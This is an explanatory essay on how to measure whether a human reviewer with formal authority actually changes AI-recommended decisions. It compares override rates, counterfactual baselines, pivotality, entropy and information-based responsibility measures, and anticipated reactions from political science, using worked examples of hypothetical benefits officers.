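# Measuring whether formal human authority changes AI-assisted decisions

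## Formal authority and actual influence

Many organisations let an AI system recommend a decision and give a named person the final say. For example, a caseworker signs a benefit refusal, or a judge sets bail after seeing a risk score. The person's right to decide comes from law, contract or procedure, and anyone can look it up. Whether the person changes the outcome is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because organisations usually record only that someone approved the decision. Economists, statisticians, psychologists and lawyers have worked on the problem, often measuring different things under the same name.

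A hypothetical benefits officer must sign every refusal that an AI system recommends. Last month the system recommended 100 refusals, and she signed 97 and granted the other three claims. Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in similar technology, which analyses food-assistance cases and flags possible problems. Under a new federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay part of the benefits themselves, so they have a financial reason to act on the flags.

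The record of 97 signatures fits at least four different officers.

One reviewer never opens the files. She grants three claims a month at random, because denying all hundred might draw her supervisor's attention. If she had to read the claims and decide them herself, she would grant about 30.

Another reviewer reads each file alongside the recommendation, looks for mistakes and finds three. In 12 of the cases she signs, she would have granted the claim if she had worked alone, because she would have missed an undeclared bank account that the system detected.

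A colleague of theirs would have refused the same 97 claims and granted the same three with no AI system in the building.

The last officer spent her first year sending back every refusal based only on a missed appointment. The team that maintains the system grew tired of this and removed missed appointments as a ground for refusal. Without that change, the system would recommend about 20 more refusals a month. She decides the hundred that still reach her exactly as she would have alone.

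All four hold formal authority, meaning the right under law, contract or procedure to make, change or stop a decision. Anyone who holds that right over an AI-assisted decision is a reviewer, whatever their job title. The right can be narrow. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, treat authority as specific to an action, so one participant may propose, another approve and another stop the work. A critic may spot a fault but have no power to stop anything. Some people who work beside an AI system have no such right. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in three domains, describes clinicians who kept the final decision and other workers who merely had to explain the system's decisions to customers.

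A recommendation is what the AI system proposes, whether a score, a ranking, a draft or an action awaiting approval. A final decision that departs from it is an override, and one that matches it is an agreement, whatever the reason for the match. Deference is agreement that occurs because of the recommendation, where the reviewer alone would have decided otherwise or would not have formed a view. An ordinary record shows overrides and agreements, but not which agreements are deference. All 97 signatures of the officer who never opens the files are deference, as are 12 of the careful checker's. Hers count even though the bank accounts were real, because the term describes only what caused the agreement, not whether she was right to agree.

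### Compared with what?

Influence is the difference a person makes to a decision or its outcome, compared with a stated alternative in which that person is absent, replaced or passive. Whether the person matters has no answer until someone specifies the alternative, and two people who specify different ones can reach different conclusions about the same officer without either being wrong.

Two alternatives come up again and again. The auto-accept baseline is what would have happened had every recommendation taken effect without review. The unaided baseline is what the reviewer would have decided without seeing the recommendation. Suppose somebody could replay the officers' month under each of these, and also under a third alternative in which the officer had never held the post and nobody reviewed anything. The number of claims with a different result would be:

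| Officer | Against auto-accept | Against her own unaided decision | Against a system that never had her as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opens the files | 3 | about 30 | 3 |
| Checks and agrees | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Would have decided the same alone | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Her standards shaped the system | 3 | 0 | 23 |

The auto-accept column is simply the count of overrides, and it cannot tell the officers apart. The unaided column does better. It picks out the officer who never reads and the officer who checks, though what it measures is the effect of the AI system on them, not their effect on the claims. It still gives the same score to an officer who happens to share the system's standards and an officer whose objections produced those standards. Only the last column separates those two, and it requires a guess about a system that nobody built. (Changes that people make in advance because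 they expect a reviewer to object are known as anticipated reactions, and they leave no override behind.)

An agency deciding whom to hire would also want to compare the checker with a colleague in the same job. If any trained colleague would have caught the same three mistakes that the checker did, then filling the post means three more mistakes are caught, whichever trained person fills it.

Researchers have to construct these baselines. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians received AI advice on all but one randomly selected patient case, and the cases without advice supplied the unaided baseline. The researchers simulated the auto-accept baseline by sampling the unaided decisions that agreed with the advice. Baselines of this kind are averages, because a reviewer cannot see the same case for the first time both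 with and without advice. Unless reviewers commit to a judgment before seeing the recommendation, researchers can estimate how much deference there is across many cases but cannot identify which individual approvals were deferential.

### Three questions that often get merged

People who ask whether the human matters tend to run together three things: whether the AI changes the person, whether the person changes the decision, and whether the changed decision improves the outcome. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, set out a statistical framework whose notation is useful for keeping them apart. For a yes-or-no decision, let

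- A denote the AI recommendation;
- D(0) denote the person's decision without the recommendation;
- D(1) denote the person's decision with it;
- Y(d) denote the outcome that follows if the decision is d.

The AI changes the person's decision wherever the decision made with the AI, D(1), differs from the one made without it, D(0). The person changes the final decision wherever D(1) differs from the AI's recommendation, A. That change is an improvement wherever the outcome of the person's decision, Y(D(1)), is better than the outcome of following the recommendation, Y(A).

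Answering one of these questions tells us little about the others. The officer who grants three claims at random changes three decisions, and if the system was right about those claims, she has made things worse. The careful checker lets the AI change her mind 12 times and overrides it three times, and both the changes and the overrides improve the results. The AI's large effect on her does not reduce her effect on the three claims, so human and machine influence do not add up to a fixed total. Any formula for a person's share in a decision has to account for this.

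The questions also need different evidence. For decisions, the auto-accept comparison is easier, because the log records both A and D(1), while observing D(0) requires somebody to withhold recommendations. For outcomes, the comparison with the AI alone is harder. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that randomising which cases arrive with a recommendation is enough to identify the difference in error rates between the person alone and the person with AI. The comparison with the AI alone yields only a range of possible values, unless the trial includes an AI-alone arm or the researchers add assumptions. The obstacle is what statisticians call selective labels, meaning that an outcome is visible only for the option somebody chose. For example, a court can see how a defendant behaves after release without cash bail, but not how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved without it.

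Much of the writing on human oversight evaluates it by outcomes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and measures its effectiveness by whether harm from the AI system becomes less likely and less severe. That seems the right test for a regulator concerned with harm, but harm may be low simply because the system is good. The test is therefore a poor way to tell whether the reviewer contributes anything unless it includes a comparison with what would happen without the reviewer. The most demanding standard the paper describes, synergy, requires the person and the AI together to outperform either alone, so testing for it requires knowing how each performs alone.

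*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a different criticism, that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional. The claimant has an interest in being able to understand and question a refusal. An officer could have great influence over refusals and still leave the claimant unable to do either.

### Formal and real authority in economics

Economists drew this distinction long before AI recommendations became a concern. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, "the right to decide", from real authority, "the effective control over decisions". For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board but barely control it. Top executives may in turn sway the board, and they often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals. In this account, information moves control down the hierarchy,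 because a superior can always overrule a subordinate but will not do so if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

The model behind this is short enough to state. A superior and a subordinate choose among several projects, at least one of which would be seriously bad for each of them, so neither will pick blindly. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises with effort. The subordinate learns it with probability e. The superior's favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α, a number above zero and at most one, measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

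E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

With probability E, the superior is informed and chooses her own favourite. Otherwise, if the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because her expected payoff from it, αB, is better than nothing and a blind choice might be worse. In this second case, he has real authority and hers is only formal. Her approval is the best she can do given what she knows, rather than a lapse.

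The model also shows why approval rates reveal so little. In its simplest version, α is the chance that the two of them prefer the same project, so she overrules a proposal with probability E(1 − α). The benefits officer's 3 percent override rate gives the value of this product but not of E and α separately. It fits an officer who studies every file (E = 1) and agrees with 97 percent of the recommendations (α = 0.97). It fits equally well an officer who studies 6 percent of the files (E = 0.06) and would reject half of all recommendations if she studied every file (α = 0.5).

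In the model, the officer reads until the marginal cost of effort equals (1 − αe)B. She therefore reads more when the stakes (B) are high, and less when the subordinate is diligent (high e) and shares her aims (high α). As α and e both approach one, her effort falls towards zero. Applied to software, this means that a reviewer paired with a very reliable system may sensibly read almost nothing, so a low reading rate alone does not prove negligence. But the model assumes she knows α. A real officer has to find it out, mostly by reading files, and if she stops reading she may not notice when the system gets worse.

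Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload and urgency. An overloaded superior ends up endorsing many proposals that she would not have chosen. They also note that formal authority can have some effect even when the superior knows nothing about the projects herself. If the subordinate can supply evidence that the worst project has been ruled out, the superior can refuse to sign until she gets it. A benefits officer who never checks the evidence but returns every file that lacks it may be doing something similar.

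The theory carries over only in part. In its model, the subordinate works less hard when the superior interferes more, which has no obvious counterpart in software, though it might have one in the firm that supplies the software. The part about information carries over well. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Park adds that the vendor's training limits which recommendations the system can produce, so some of the control may sit with a company that does not appear in the approval record. Zheng and colleagues count approval as substantive only if the reviewer can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate. These conditions make influence possible, but an officer could have all of them without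 ever opening a file.

### Why the question became practical

Legislators and companies now rely on human decision-makers as a safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and California employers will soon need a person behind any AI-driven decision to fire or discipline a worker, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026). Senior staff at the leading AI companies still make major decisions such as whether to deploy a model, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) warns that "formal human authorization may not guarantee a human decision". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that some protections in EU data law cover only decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to put a person somewhere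 in the process and say little about what the person does. (What courts and regulators accept as real involvement is a separate matter.) The paper advises readers to ask what effect the person has and what work supports the claim, and to treat a person with no evident effect as probable humanwashing, its term for using a human presence to make a system look safe. This is a fair test for a supplier's claims, but it is unreliable when applied to an approval record alone, because an officer whose objections reshaped the system may look the same in that record as one who never opens a file.

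## Formulas for a person's share in a decision

Researchers have proposed many formulas for how much a person contributes to a decision made with an AI system, and the same reviewer can score 0 on one and 1 on another. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which deals with credit for AI-assisted mathematics, advises against stating a percentage split between human and machine, because such a number has no stable meaning unless its author says what it measures. Contributions can also depend on each other. For example, a person may simplify a problem so that the AI can prove a lemma, which the person then needs to finish the proof.

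As before, A is the recommendation, Y is the outcome, and D(0) and D(1) are the decisions without and with the recommendation. D alone means D(1).

### Overrides and what they achieve

The simplest candidate is the override rate,

P(D ≠ A),

the probability that the final decision departs from the recommendation. Anyone with a log of recommendations and decisions can calculate it. It measures the person's effect against the auto-accept baseline, and each of the four benefits officers scores 3 percent.

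The rate at which reviewers reject or correct an AI's output is a poor guide to the quality of their review. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking rejection and correction rates when an organisation claims to have human oversight, but warns that a high correction rate need not mean good oversight and asks for qualitative case reviews as well. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) similarly proposes looking at the quality of overrides and at whether reviewers could change outcomes.

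Whether the overrides help depends on the outcome difference against the auto-accept baseline,

E[Y(D) − Y(A)],

where E stands for the average over cases and higher values of Y are better. Agreements add nothing to this average, because Y(D) and Y(A) are then the same. The difference therefore equals the override rate multiplied by the average gain per override. If all mistakes are equally bad, an officer who overrides 2 percent of recommendations and is always right does more good than one who overrides 20 percent and is right half the time. The log supplies the override rate, but selective labels make the average gain hard to obtain.

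The answer also depends on how one weighs different mistakes, and more data on a person's decisions would not settle which weights are right. Ben-Michael and colleagues set the loss from one kind of error at 1 and let the loss from the other vary. Suppose an officer's overrides prevent four wrongful refusals but cause six wrongful payments. The overrides make things worse if the two errors are equally bad, but better if a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful payment, because they then avoid a loss of eight and cause a loss of six.

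### Decisions with and without advice

The AI's effect on the reviewer is the average of D(1) − D(0), counting a refusal as 1 and a grant as 0. An experimenter can estimate it by withholding the recommendation in randomly chosen cases and comparing the refusal rates. But changes in opposite directions cancel out in this average. If the officer refuses 40 percent of claims both with and without advice, the average effect is zero. The advice may have changed none of her decisions, or as many as 80 percent of them if it turned all her refusals into grants and an equal number of grants into refusals.

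Comparing agreement rates helps. If the system keeps producing recommendations in the withheld cases without showing them, then

P(D(1) = A) − P(D(0) = A)

is the share of decisions that the advice changed, provided that advice never pushes the officer away from what it recommends. I.e. the formula fails for an officer who distrusts the system enough to refuse a claim because the system wanted to grant it.

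Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, use a measure that is closer to deference. They assume that the researcher knows the reviewer's own judgment before she sees the advice, and they define her reliance as

P(D = A | D(0) ≠ A),

the probability that she ends up with the recommendation when it differs from her own judgment. An officer who never forms a view of her own has no score. Asking her for one first would solve that problem, but it would also make her do something that she does not ordinarily do.

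Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow the advice from whether they follow it in the right cases. Suppose the system judges 90 of 100 claims correctly, an officer working alone also judges 90 correctly, and they are never both wrong. They disagree on 20 claims, and each is right on ten of them. One officer keeps her own judgment in exactly the ten cases where she is right, and makes 100 correct decisions. A second officer with the same unaided judgments also keeps hers in ten of the 20, but she picks them at random and makes about 90 correct decisions, no more than the system alone. Both have a reliance of 50 percent. If the files contain enough to show who is right, 50 percent is also the best level of reliance, so neither officer follows the advice too often or too seldom. Guo and colleagues call the second officer's shortfall "discrimination loss", the loss from failing to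 tell when the advice is better than one's own judgment.

### Different reviewers, same case

An organisation can test whether it matters who holds the post by giving the same case to several reviewers and seeing how often they disagree. If a share p of a large pool of reviewers would refuse a claim, two of them picked at random will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). When 70 percent would refuse, that probability is 42 percent.

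A small spread may mean that the officers all read the file carefully and reached the same conclusion, or that they all accepted the recommendation without reading anything. Measuring the spread with and without recommendations helps distinguish the two, because officers who disagree when unaided and agree when advised are probably agreeing because of the advice. A large spread shows that a claimant's outcome depends on which officer decides the case, but that may only mean that the officers are inconsistent.

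Most offices give each case to one officer, so researchers look for places that assign cases more or less at random and compare the officers' refusal rates. Ben-Michael and colleagues list several studies that use these differences. Refusal rates understate how much officers' decisions differ, because two officers who each refuse 40 percent of claims may be refusing different people.

### Pivotality and the three-signature rule

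Some decisions need several people's approval. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's degree of responsibility for a result as

1/(N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before that person's choice would decide the result. Anyone whose choice was not a cause of the result scores 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before any single vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6. In an election won by 5 votes to 4, every vote for the winner was decisive and each scores 1. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure matches, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility themselves.

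Now suppose an AI system recommends a large payment, which goes out only if three officials all sign.

| What the officials do | Result | Score for the result |
|---|---|---|
| All three sign | Paid | 1 for each signer |
| One refuses | Blocked | 1 for the refuser, 0 for the signers |
| Two refuse | Blocked | 1/2 for each refuser, 0 for the signer |
| All three refuse | Blocked | 1/3 for each refuser |

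When all three officials refuse, two would have to sign before the third's refusal became decisive, so N is 2. The scores also depend on the approval rule. If any two signatures were enough and all three officials signed, each would score 1/2 instead of 1, because one colleague would have to refuse before that official's signature became decisive.

Under the original rule, all three officials score 1 for the payment even if none of them has read the file. A benefits officer who signs every refusal unread also scores 1 for each, because no refusal takes effect without her signature. Pivotality compares the outcome with what would have happened had she refused to sign, whereas influence compares it with what would have happened had she been absent, replaced or passive. For a single reviewer with the final say, pivotality therefore measures something close to formal authority.

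*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a gate, where nothing happens until a person signs, from a switch, where the decision goes ahead unless a person steps in. On this account, someone who oversees a switch and lets a decision through makes no causal difference to it, although her vigilance still has value because she would have stopped a bad one. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the same person a score of 1, because a veto would have changed the result. If the person at a gate goes on leave, claims pile up instead of going through, so the auto-accept baseline there describes a redesigned process rather than the effect of her absence.

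Another weakness comes from counting only the smallest number of changes. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example with three players, whom we can imagine as a director and two analysts. A payment stops only if the director and at least one analyst object, and nobody objects. Each of the three scores 1/2 for the payment, even though only the director's objection is indispensable. The paper favors a measure based on the Shapley value, which considers every order in which the three could object and gives each person the fraction of orders in which their objection is the one that stops the payment. The director gets 2/3 and each analyst gets 1/6.

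### The entropy measure

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, object that pivotality applies only to a known set of actions with a known result. A designer needs an average over many uncertain future cases. Their own measure uses entropy, which quantifies uncertainty.

Imagine trying to guess an officer's next decision. If she refuses every claim, there is nothing to guess and the entropy is 0. If she refuses half of them with no visible pattern, the entropy is 1 bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If she refuses 90 percent, "refusal" is usually a good guess, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. In general, for a decision that goes one way with probability p,

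H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The responsibility measure then takes three steps.

1. Calculate H(D), the entropy of the final decisions, ignoring the recommendations.
2. Sort the cases by recommendation, calculate the entropy of the decisions within each group, and average the results in proportion to the size of the groups. This is H(D|A), the uncertainty about the decision that remains once one knows the recommendation.
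3. Divide: Resp = H(D|A)/H(D).

A score of 0 means the recommendation completely determines the decision. A score of 1 means knowing the recommendation does not help predict the decision.

This is the simplified version, for a system whose only relevant output is a recommendation. Douer and Meyer's full definition conditions on everything the system measured and calculated, which can change the score substantially. Suppose the officer applies consistent rules to a file, and the system has all the information from the file that those rules use. Her decisions are then fully predictable from the system's data, so she scores 0 on the full definition even if she often overrides the recommendation.

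Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves an operator to decide whether to engage. The operator and the system observe different properties of the object, and each has a sensitivity, meaning an ability to tell targets from non-targets. When the system is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, her responsibility is below 20 percent, and when it is more than three times as sensitive, her responsibility is close to zero. When the two are equally sensitive, her responsibility is 40 to 60 percent if both are good and 60 to 80 percent if both are poor, because a poor system's advice adds little even to a poor operator's judgment.

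Her share also depends on whether she and the designers want the same things. When the system is three times as sensitive as she is, her share rises from less than 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent if her threshold for engaging differs from the system's by a factor of more than ten. She then has a reason to depart from the advice, however accurate it is.

Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even where people hold major functions, and that broad policies of keeping a human in the loop are therefore misleading. In their model, the operator has the same share whether the system waits for her approval or proceeds unless she aborts, because the same information flows in both cases. This means that Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch makes no difference to this measure.

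These figures assume a stable system, known probabilities, and a rational user who knows how good the system is and makes the best use of its advice. Such a user should follow a much better adviser nearly all the time, so the low share is partly a consequence of the assumptions. I think the result is a warning that even a conscientious reviewer may contribute little when the system is much better than she is. Someone who stubbornly ignored good advice would have a higher share than the model predicts. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a strong correlation between the model's predictions and measured responsibility in laboratory tests. Stability is also a demanding assumption, because an officer who is still learning when to trust the system has no single set of probabilities to put into the formula.

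### One hundred invented decisions

The general formula does not assume a rational user, so it works on any log with enough decisions. Suppose an AI system recommends refusing 50 of 100 claims and granting the other 50. Ten of the recommendations are wrong, five in each group. Five reviewers handle the same claims.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Resp | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 0% | 0 | 90 |
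| Overrides 10% at random, five in each group | 10% | 0.47 | about 82 |
| Overrides exactly the ten wrong recommendations | 10% | 0.47 | 100 |
| Flips a coin | about 50% | about 1 | about 50 |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 0 | 10 |

The two reviewers who override 10 percent get the same score. Each ends up with 50 refusals and 50 grants, so H(D) is 1 bit. Among the 50 recommended refusals, each refuses 45 claims and grants five, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. The entropy is the same for the recommended grants, so H(D|A) and the ratio are both 0.47. The score does not depend on whether the decisions are correct. The random overrider can expect to correct one wrong recommendation and reverse nine correct ones, while her colleague corrects all ten wrong recommendations.

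A reviewer therefore raises her score by being hard to predict from the recommendation, whether or not she is right. The coin-flipper gets the highest score and the contrarian gets 0, although all of the contrarian's decisions differ from what auto-accept would have produced. This matters less in Douer and Meyer's weapon example, because a rational operator departs from the advice only when she has her own information or priorities. In a real log, unpredictability may also come from tiredness or carelessness.

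The score also depends on things that have little to do with the reviewer. If all ten overrides turn refusals into grants, H(D|A) falls to 0.36 and H(D) to 0.97, and the score is 0.37 instead of 0.47. If the log contains only recommended refusals, the recommendation is the same in every case and cannot help predict the decision. H(D|A) then equals H(D), and any officer who makes at least one override scores 1, including one who grants three claims at random without opening a file.

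### Judging a single past decision

Inquiries usually concern a single event, which has no distribution from which to calculate an entropy. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) starts with the case of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The paper proposes two measures for such cases.

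One concerns information. It compares the probabilities that a rational person would assign on all the evidence with those she would assign on the system's evidence alone and on her own evidence alone. If d(system) and d(own) are the distances from the full-evidence probabilities to the other two, the person's share is

d(system) / (d(system) + d(own)).

The person's share is 0 if her own evidence changes nothing. It is 0.5 if each body of evidence alone leads to the same probabilities, but the two combined lead to different ones. The calculation assumes that she combined the evidence rationally, so it gives a benchmark, not a record of what she thought.

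The other measure scores how reasonable her action was given what she knew. It equals e raised to the expected utility of the chosen action, divided by e raised to the expected utility of the best one. An action one unit worse than the best scores about 0.37, but the score depends on the unit. If an analyst records the same utilities in units a tenth of the size, the gap becomes ten and the score falls to about 0.00005. The ranking of actions stays the same, so it seems more useful than the score itself.

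### Who supplied the information

Several recent proposals try to separate the person's information from the AI system's. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) recommend partial information decomposition. This method first measures the information that two sources together provide about a target, which is the amount that the target's entropy falls when the sources are known. In an approval process, the sources could be the AI's recommendation and the reviewer's own first judgment, and the target could be the correct decision. The method then divides the total into information that only the person has, information that only the AI has, redundant information that both have, and synergistic information that is available only from the two together.

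There are only three equations for these four unknowns, so a further rule is needed to fix their values. In the earlier example of 100 claims, the officer and the system are each right about 90 and never both wrong. If half the claims deserve refusal and the errors fall evenly, each judgment alone carries 0.53 bits about the correct decision, and the two together carry 0.80. A common rule sets the redundant part equal to the information in the less informative source, here 0.53 bits. The officer then has no unique information, and the remaining 0.27 bits are synergy. But the equations also permit a redundant part of 0.26 bits, which leaves 0.27 bits unique to the officer, 0.27 unique to the system and no synergy. Riedl and Rosas accept that no rule for redundancy is best in every setting. Anyone who reports a person's unique contribution in bits should therefore say which rule they used.

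Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, applied the method to people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again in conversation with a language model. They found a positive synergistic part, which they take as evidence that people were doing more than adopting the AI's answers. They also used a separate statistical model to compare these conversations with an older data set in which 1,621 people received one-way advice. The people in that data set gained almost entirely by deferring to the AI when it was right, and they did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. An approval queue looks more like one-way advice than like a conversation, so I don't expect the positive result from the conversations to carry over.

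*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures the value of information instead of its quantity. One version of its measure is how much the best possible use of human decisions could improve on the AI's predictions. For the 100 claims, this is zero if all mistakes are equally bad. Where the officer and the system disagree, each is right half the time, so someone who sees only their two judgments cannot get more than 90 claims right. The pair of judgments carried an extra 0.27 bits but adds nothing to the number of correct decisions. If wrongful refusals are worse than wrongful payments, however, the officer's judgment becomes valuable, because granting every disputed claim prevents all the wrongful refusals. This measures what her judgments could contribute, and she may contribute much less in practice.

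One reason is that people can misuse overlapping information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of AI assistance into the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge and the distortion from how she uses it. The paper concentrates on correlation neglect, which means treating the recommendation as independent of one's own information when both rest on shared evidence. For example, an officer who has noticed a large deposit on a bank statement may become more confident when the system recommends refusal, without realising that the system relied on the same deposit.

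### Causal effects that do not add up

Other recent work compares the probability of an outcome under two policies. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, criticise Shapley-based methods for blaming people more simply because they contribute more. They define blame as

max{0, P(bad outcome | actual policy) − P(bad outcome | reference policy)}.

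In their main application, the actual policy lets an AI system decide the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person, while the reference policy leaves every case to people. They then discount the blame for any gain in efficiency. The formula replaces a negative difference with zero, so it records added harm but not prevented harm. That may suit an inquiry into blame, but it gives no credit to a reviewer who only prevented mistakes.

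In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) measure one participant's effect as the change in an outcome's probability when that participant takes one action instead of a reference action. They prove, within their model, that for some outcomes these effects do not add up to the total when people and AI systems influence each other in a loop. An officer whose objections change later recommendations is part of such a loop. The effects can also fail to add up without a loop. If either of two reviewers would stop a wrong payment, removing one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, yet the payment goes out if both are absent. Dividing a decision into percentages that add up to 100 therefore requires an extra rule, such as the Shapley value, and different rules give different percentages.

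### What each formula needs

Most of these formulas answer one of the three questions that people tend to merge.

| Formula | What one needs to know | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, P(D ≠ A) | Recommendations and final decisions | Does the person change the decision, compared with auto-accept? |
| Outcome difference, E[Y(D) − Y(A)] | The above, plus the outcomes of rejected recommendations and a weight for each kind of mistake | Does the changed decision improve the outcome? |
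| Effect of advice, average of D(1) − D(0) | Decisions in cases with and without advice, assigned at random | Does the AI change the person? |
| Reliance, P(D = A given D(0) ≠ A) | The reviewer's own judgment before she sees the advice | Does the AI change the person? |
| Spread, 2p(1 − p) | Several reviewers' decisions on the same case | Does the person change the decision, compared with a colleague? |
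| Pivotality, 1/(N + 1) | The approval rule and everyone's choices | Does the person change the decision, compared with making the opposite choice? |
| Entropy ratio, H(D\|A)/H(D) | Many decisions under stable conditions, with more than one kind of recommendation | None directly; it measures how poorly the recommendation predicts the decision |
| Information decomposition | The reviewer's own judgment, the recommendation, the correct decision and a rule for redundancy | None directly; it measures what the person and the AI know |
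| Added value of human judgment | Human judgments, AI predictions, correct decisions and the cost of each mistake | Could the person improve the outcome? |
| Rise in the probability of harm | A causal model of the process and a reference policy | Does the actual policy make the outcome worse? |

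## Influence that leaves no override in the record

An override rate measures only what a reviewer does after a recommendation reaches her. It leaves out anything she did earlier to change which recommendations reach her, and anything she would do if something went wrong. For example, the benefits officer whose objections reshaped the system affects about 20 claims a month, none of which are among her three overrides. The count can also overstate a reviewer's influence. A reviewer who corrects the same mistake every week for a year has a long list of overrides partly because she never got anyone to fix it.

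Political scientists and sociologists ran into this problem in the 1950s and 1960s, when they were trying to find out who ran American cities.

### Position, reputation and decisions won

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used the Shapley value to calculate a voter's power from formal position alone, as set by the voting rules. Their measure doesn't depend on what anyone does, so, like pivotality, it gives the maximum score to an officer who has the final say but never opens a file.

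The sociologist Floyd Hunter studied Atlanta's elite by reputation, asking well-informed people who the most influential residents were. This method can find somebody who holds no office and never speaks at a meeting, but informants may repeat gossip or name people with impressive titles. The equivalent for an AI system would be to ask its developers whose objections they worry about. Even mistaken answers deserve some weight, because developers design around the objections they expect.

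As Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Robert Dahl studied decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven, and judged the most influential people to be those who successfully initiated policy proposals. These were different people in each area, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. The override rate is the same type of measure, because it counts how often the reviewer prevails over the recommendation.

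Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that such studies look for power only where somebody makes a decision, and so miss grievances that never become issues. Baldwin thinks this was a fair criticism of one of Dahl's measures but unfair to Dahl, who used six and discussed non-issues in the same book. On this reading, the dispute was mostly about how to observe power, and much less about what power is. AI-assisted decisions raise the same problem of observation. Few people would deny that the officer who changed the system has influence, but it is difficult to find evidence of it.

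### Anticipated reactions

Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, said that public opinion had forced the office to change its policy only once. Yet its officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a proposed move, and dropped or altered proposals accordingly. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions.

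The rule also makes a high success rate hard to interpret. Bachrach and Baratz describe a US president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will probably accept. Congress passes all of them, but this doesn't show that the president has power over Congress. Similarly, if a reviewer approves all of an AI system's recommendations, the reviewer may be passive and let the system decide, or the system's developers may have fitted it closely to a demanding reviewer.

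Suppose a bank uses an AI system to draft replies to complaints, and a compliance officer must approve each reply. In January she sends back 30 of 100 drafts because they promise a refund by a particular date. The developers then instruct the system never to promise dates, and in June she sends back two. Her override rate has fallen from 30 to 2 percent because her objection now applies to every draft. The adjustment can also happen without any developer thinking about her. If the bank trains the system on her approvals and rejections, the system will tend to produce fewer drafts of the kind she rejects. (It may also come to produce drafts whose faults she doesn't notice.)

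The same fall could also happen because she stopped reading, or because the bank's lawyers banned refund dates for reasons of their own. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate the second possibility with an armed sentry who orders a man to halt. If the man is a trained soldier who would obey any sentry, the gun is not why he stops.

They also list conditions that a threat must meet before it gives anyone power, which an AI team can use as questions. The person threatened must know what is expected, see the sanction as a loss, mind that loss more than what they would give up by complying, and believe that the other person would carry out the threat. A reviewer who sends drafts back without giving reasons does not meet the first condition. If a clerk quietly rewrites the rejected drafts, the developers lose nothing and have little reason to change the system.

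Developers may also guess wrong and, for example, remove every mention of refunds when the officer objected only to the dates. She has then caused a change she never wanted, which is influence but hardly control.

Herbert Simon took up the measurement problem in a 1953 article on political power. If influence means that one person's behaviour causes another's, anticipation complicates the direction of cause, because the developers act first, in response to what they expect the officer to do. Dahl eventually changed his definition to deal with such cases. According to Baldwin, the 1976 edition of Dahl's textbook defined influence in terms of one person's preferences leading to a change in another's behaviour, so the influential person no longer had to do anything. This suggests testing whether the system changes when the reviewer's preferences change.

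Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), applied a test of this kind to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They pointed out that congressional hearings would be just as rare if regulatory agencies already did what Congress wanted, because Congress could then save hearings for agencies that didn't. Critics had taken the rarity of hearings as evidence that agencies did as they pleased.

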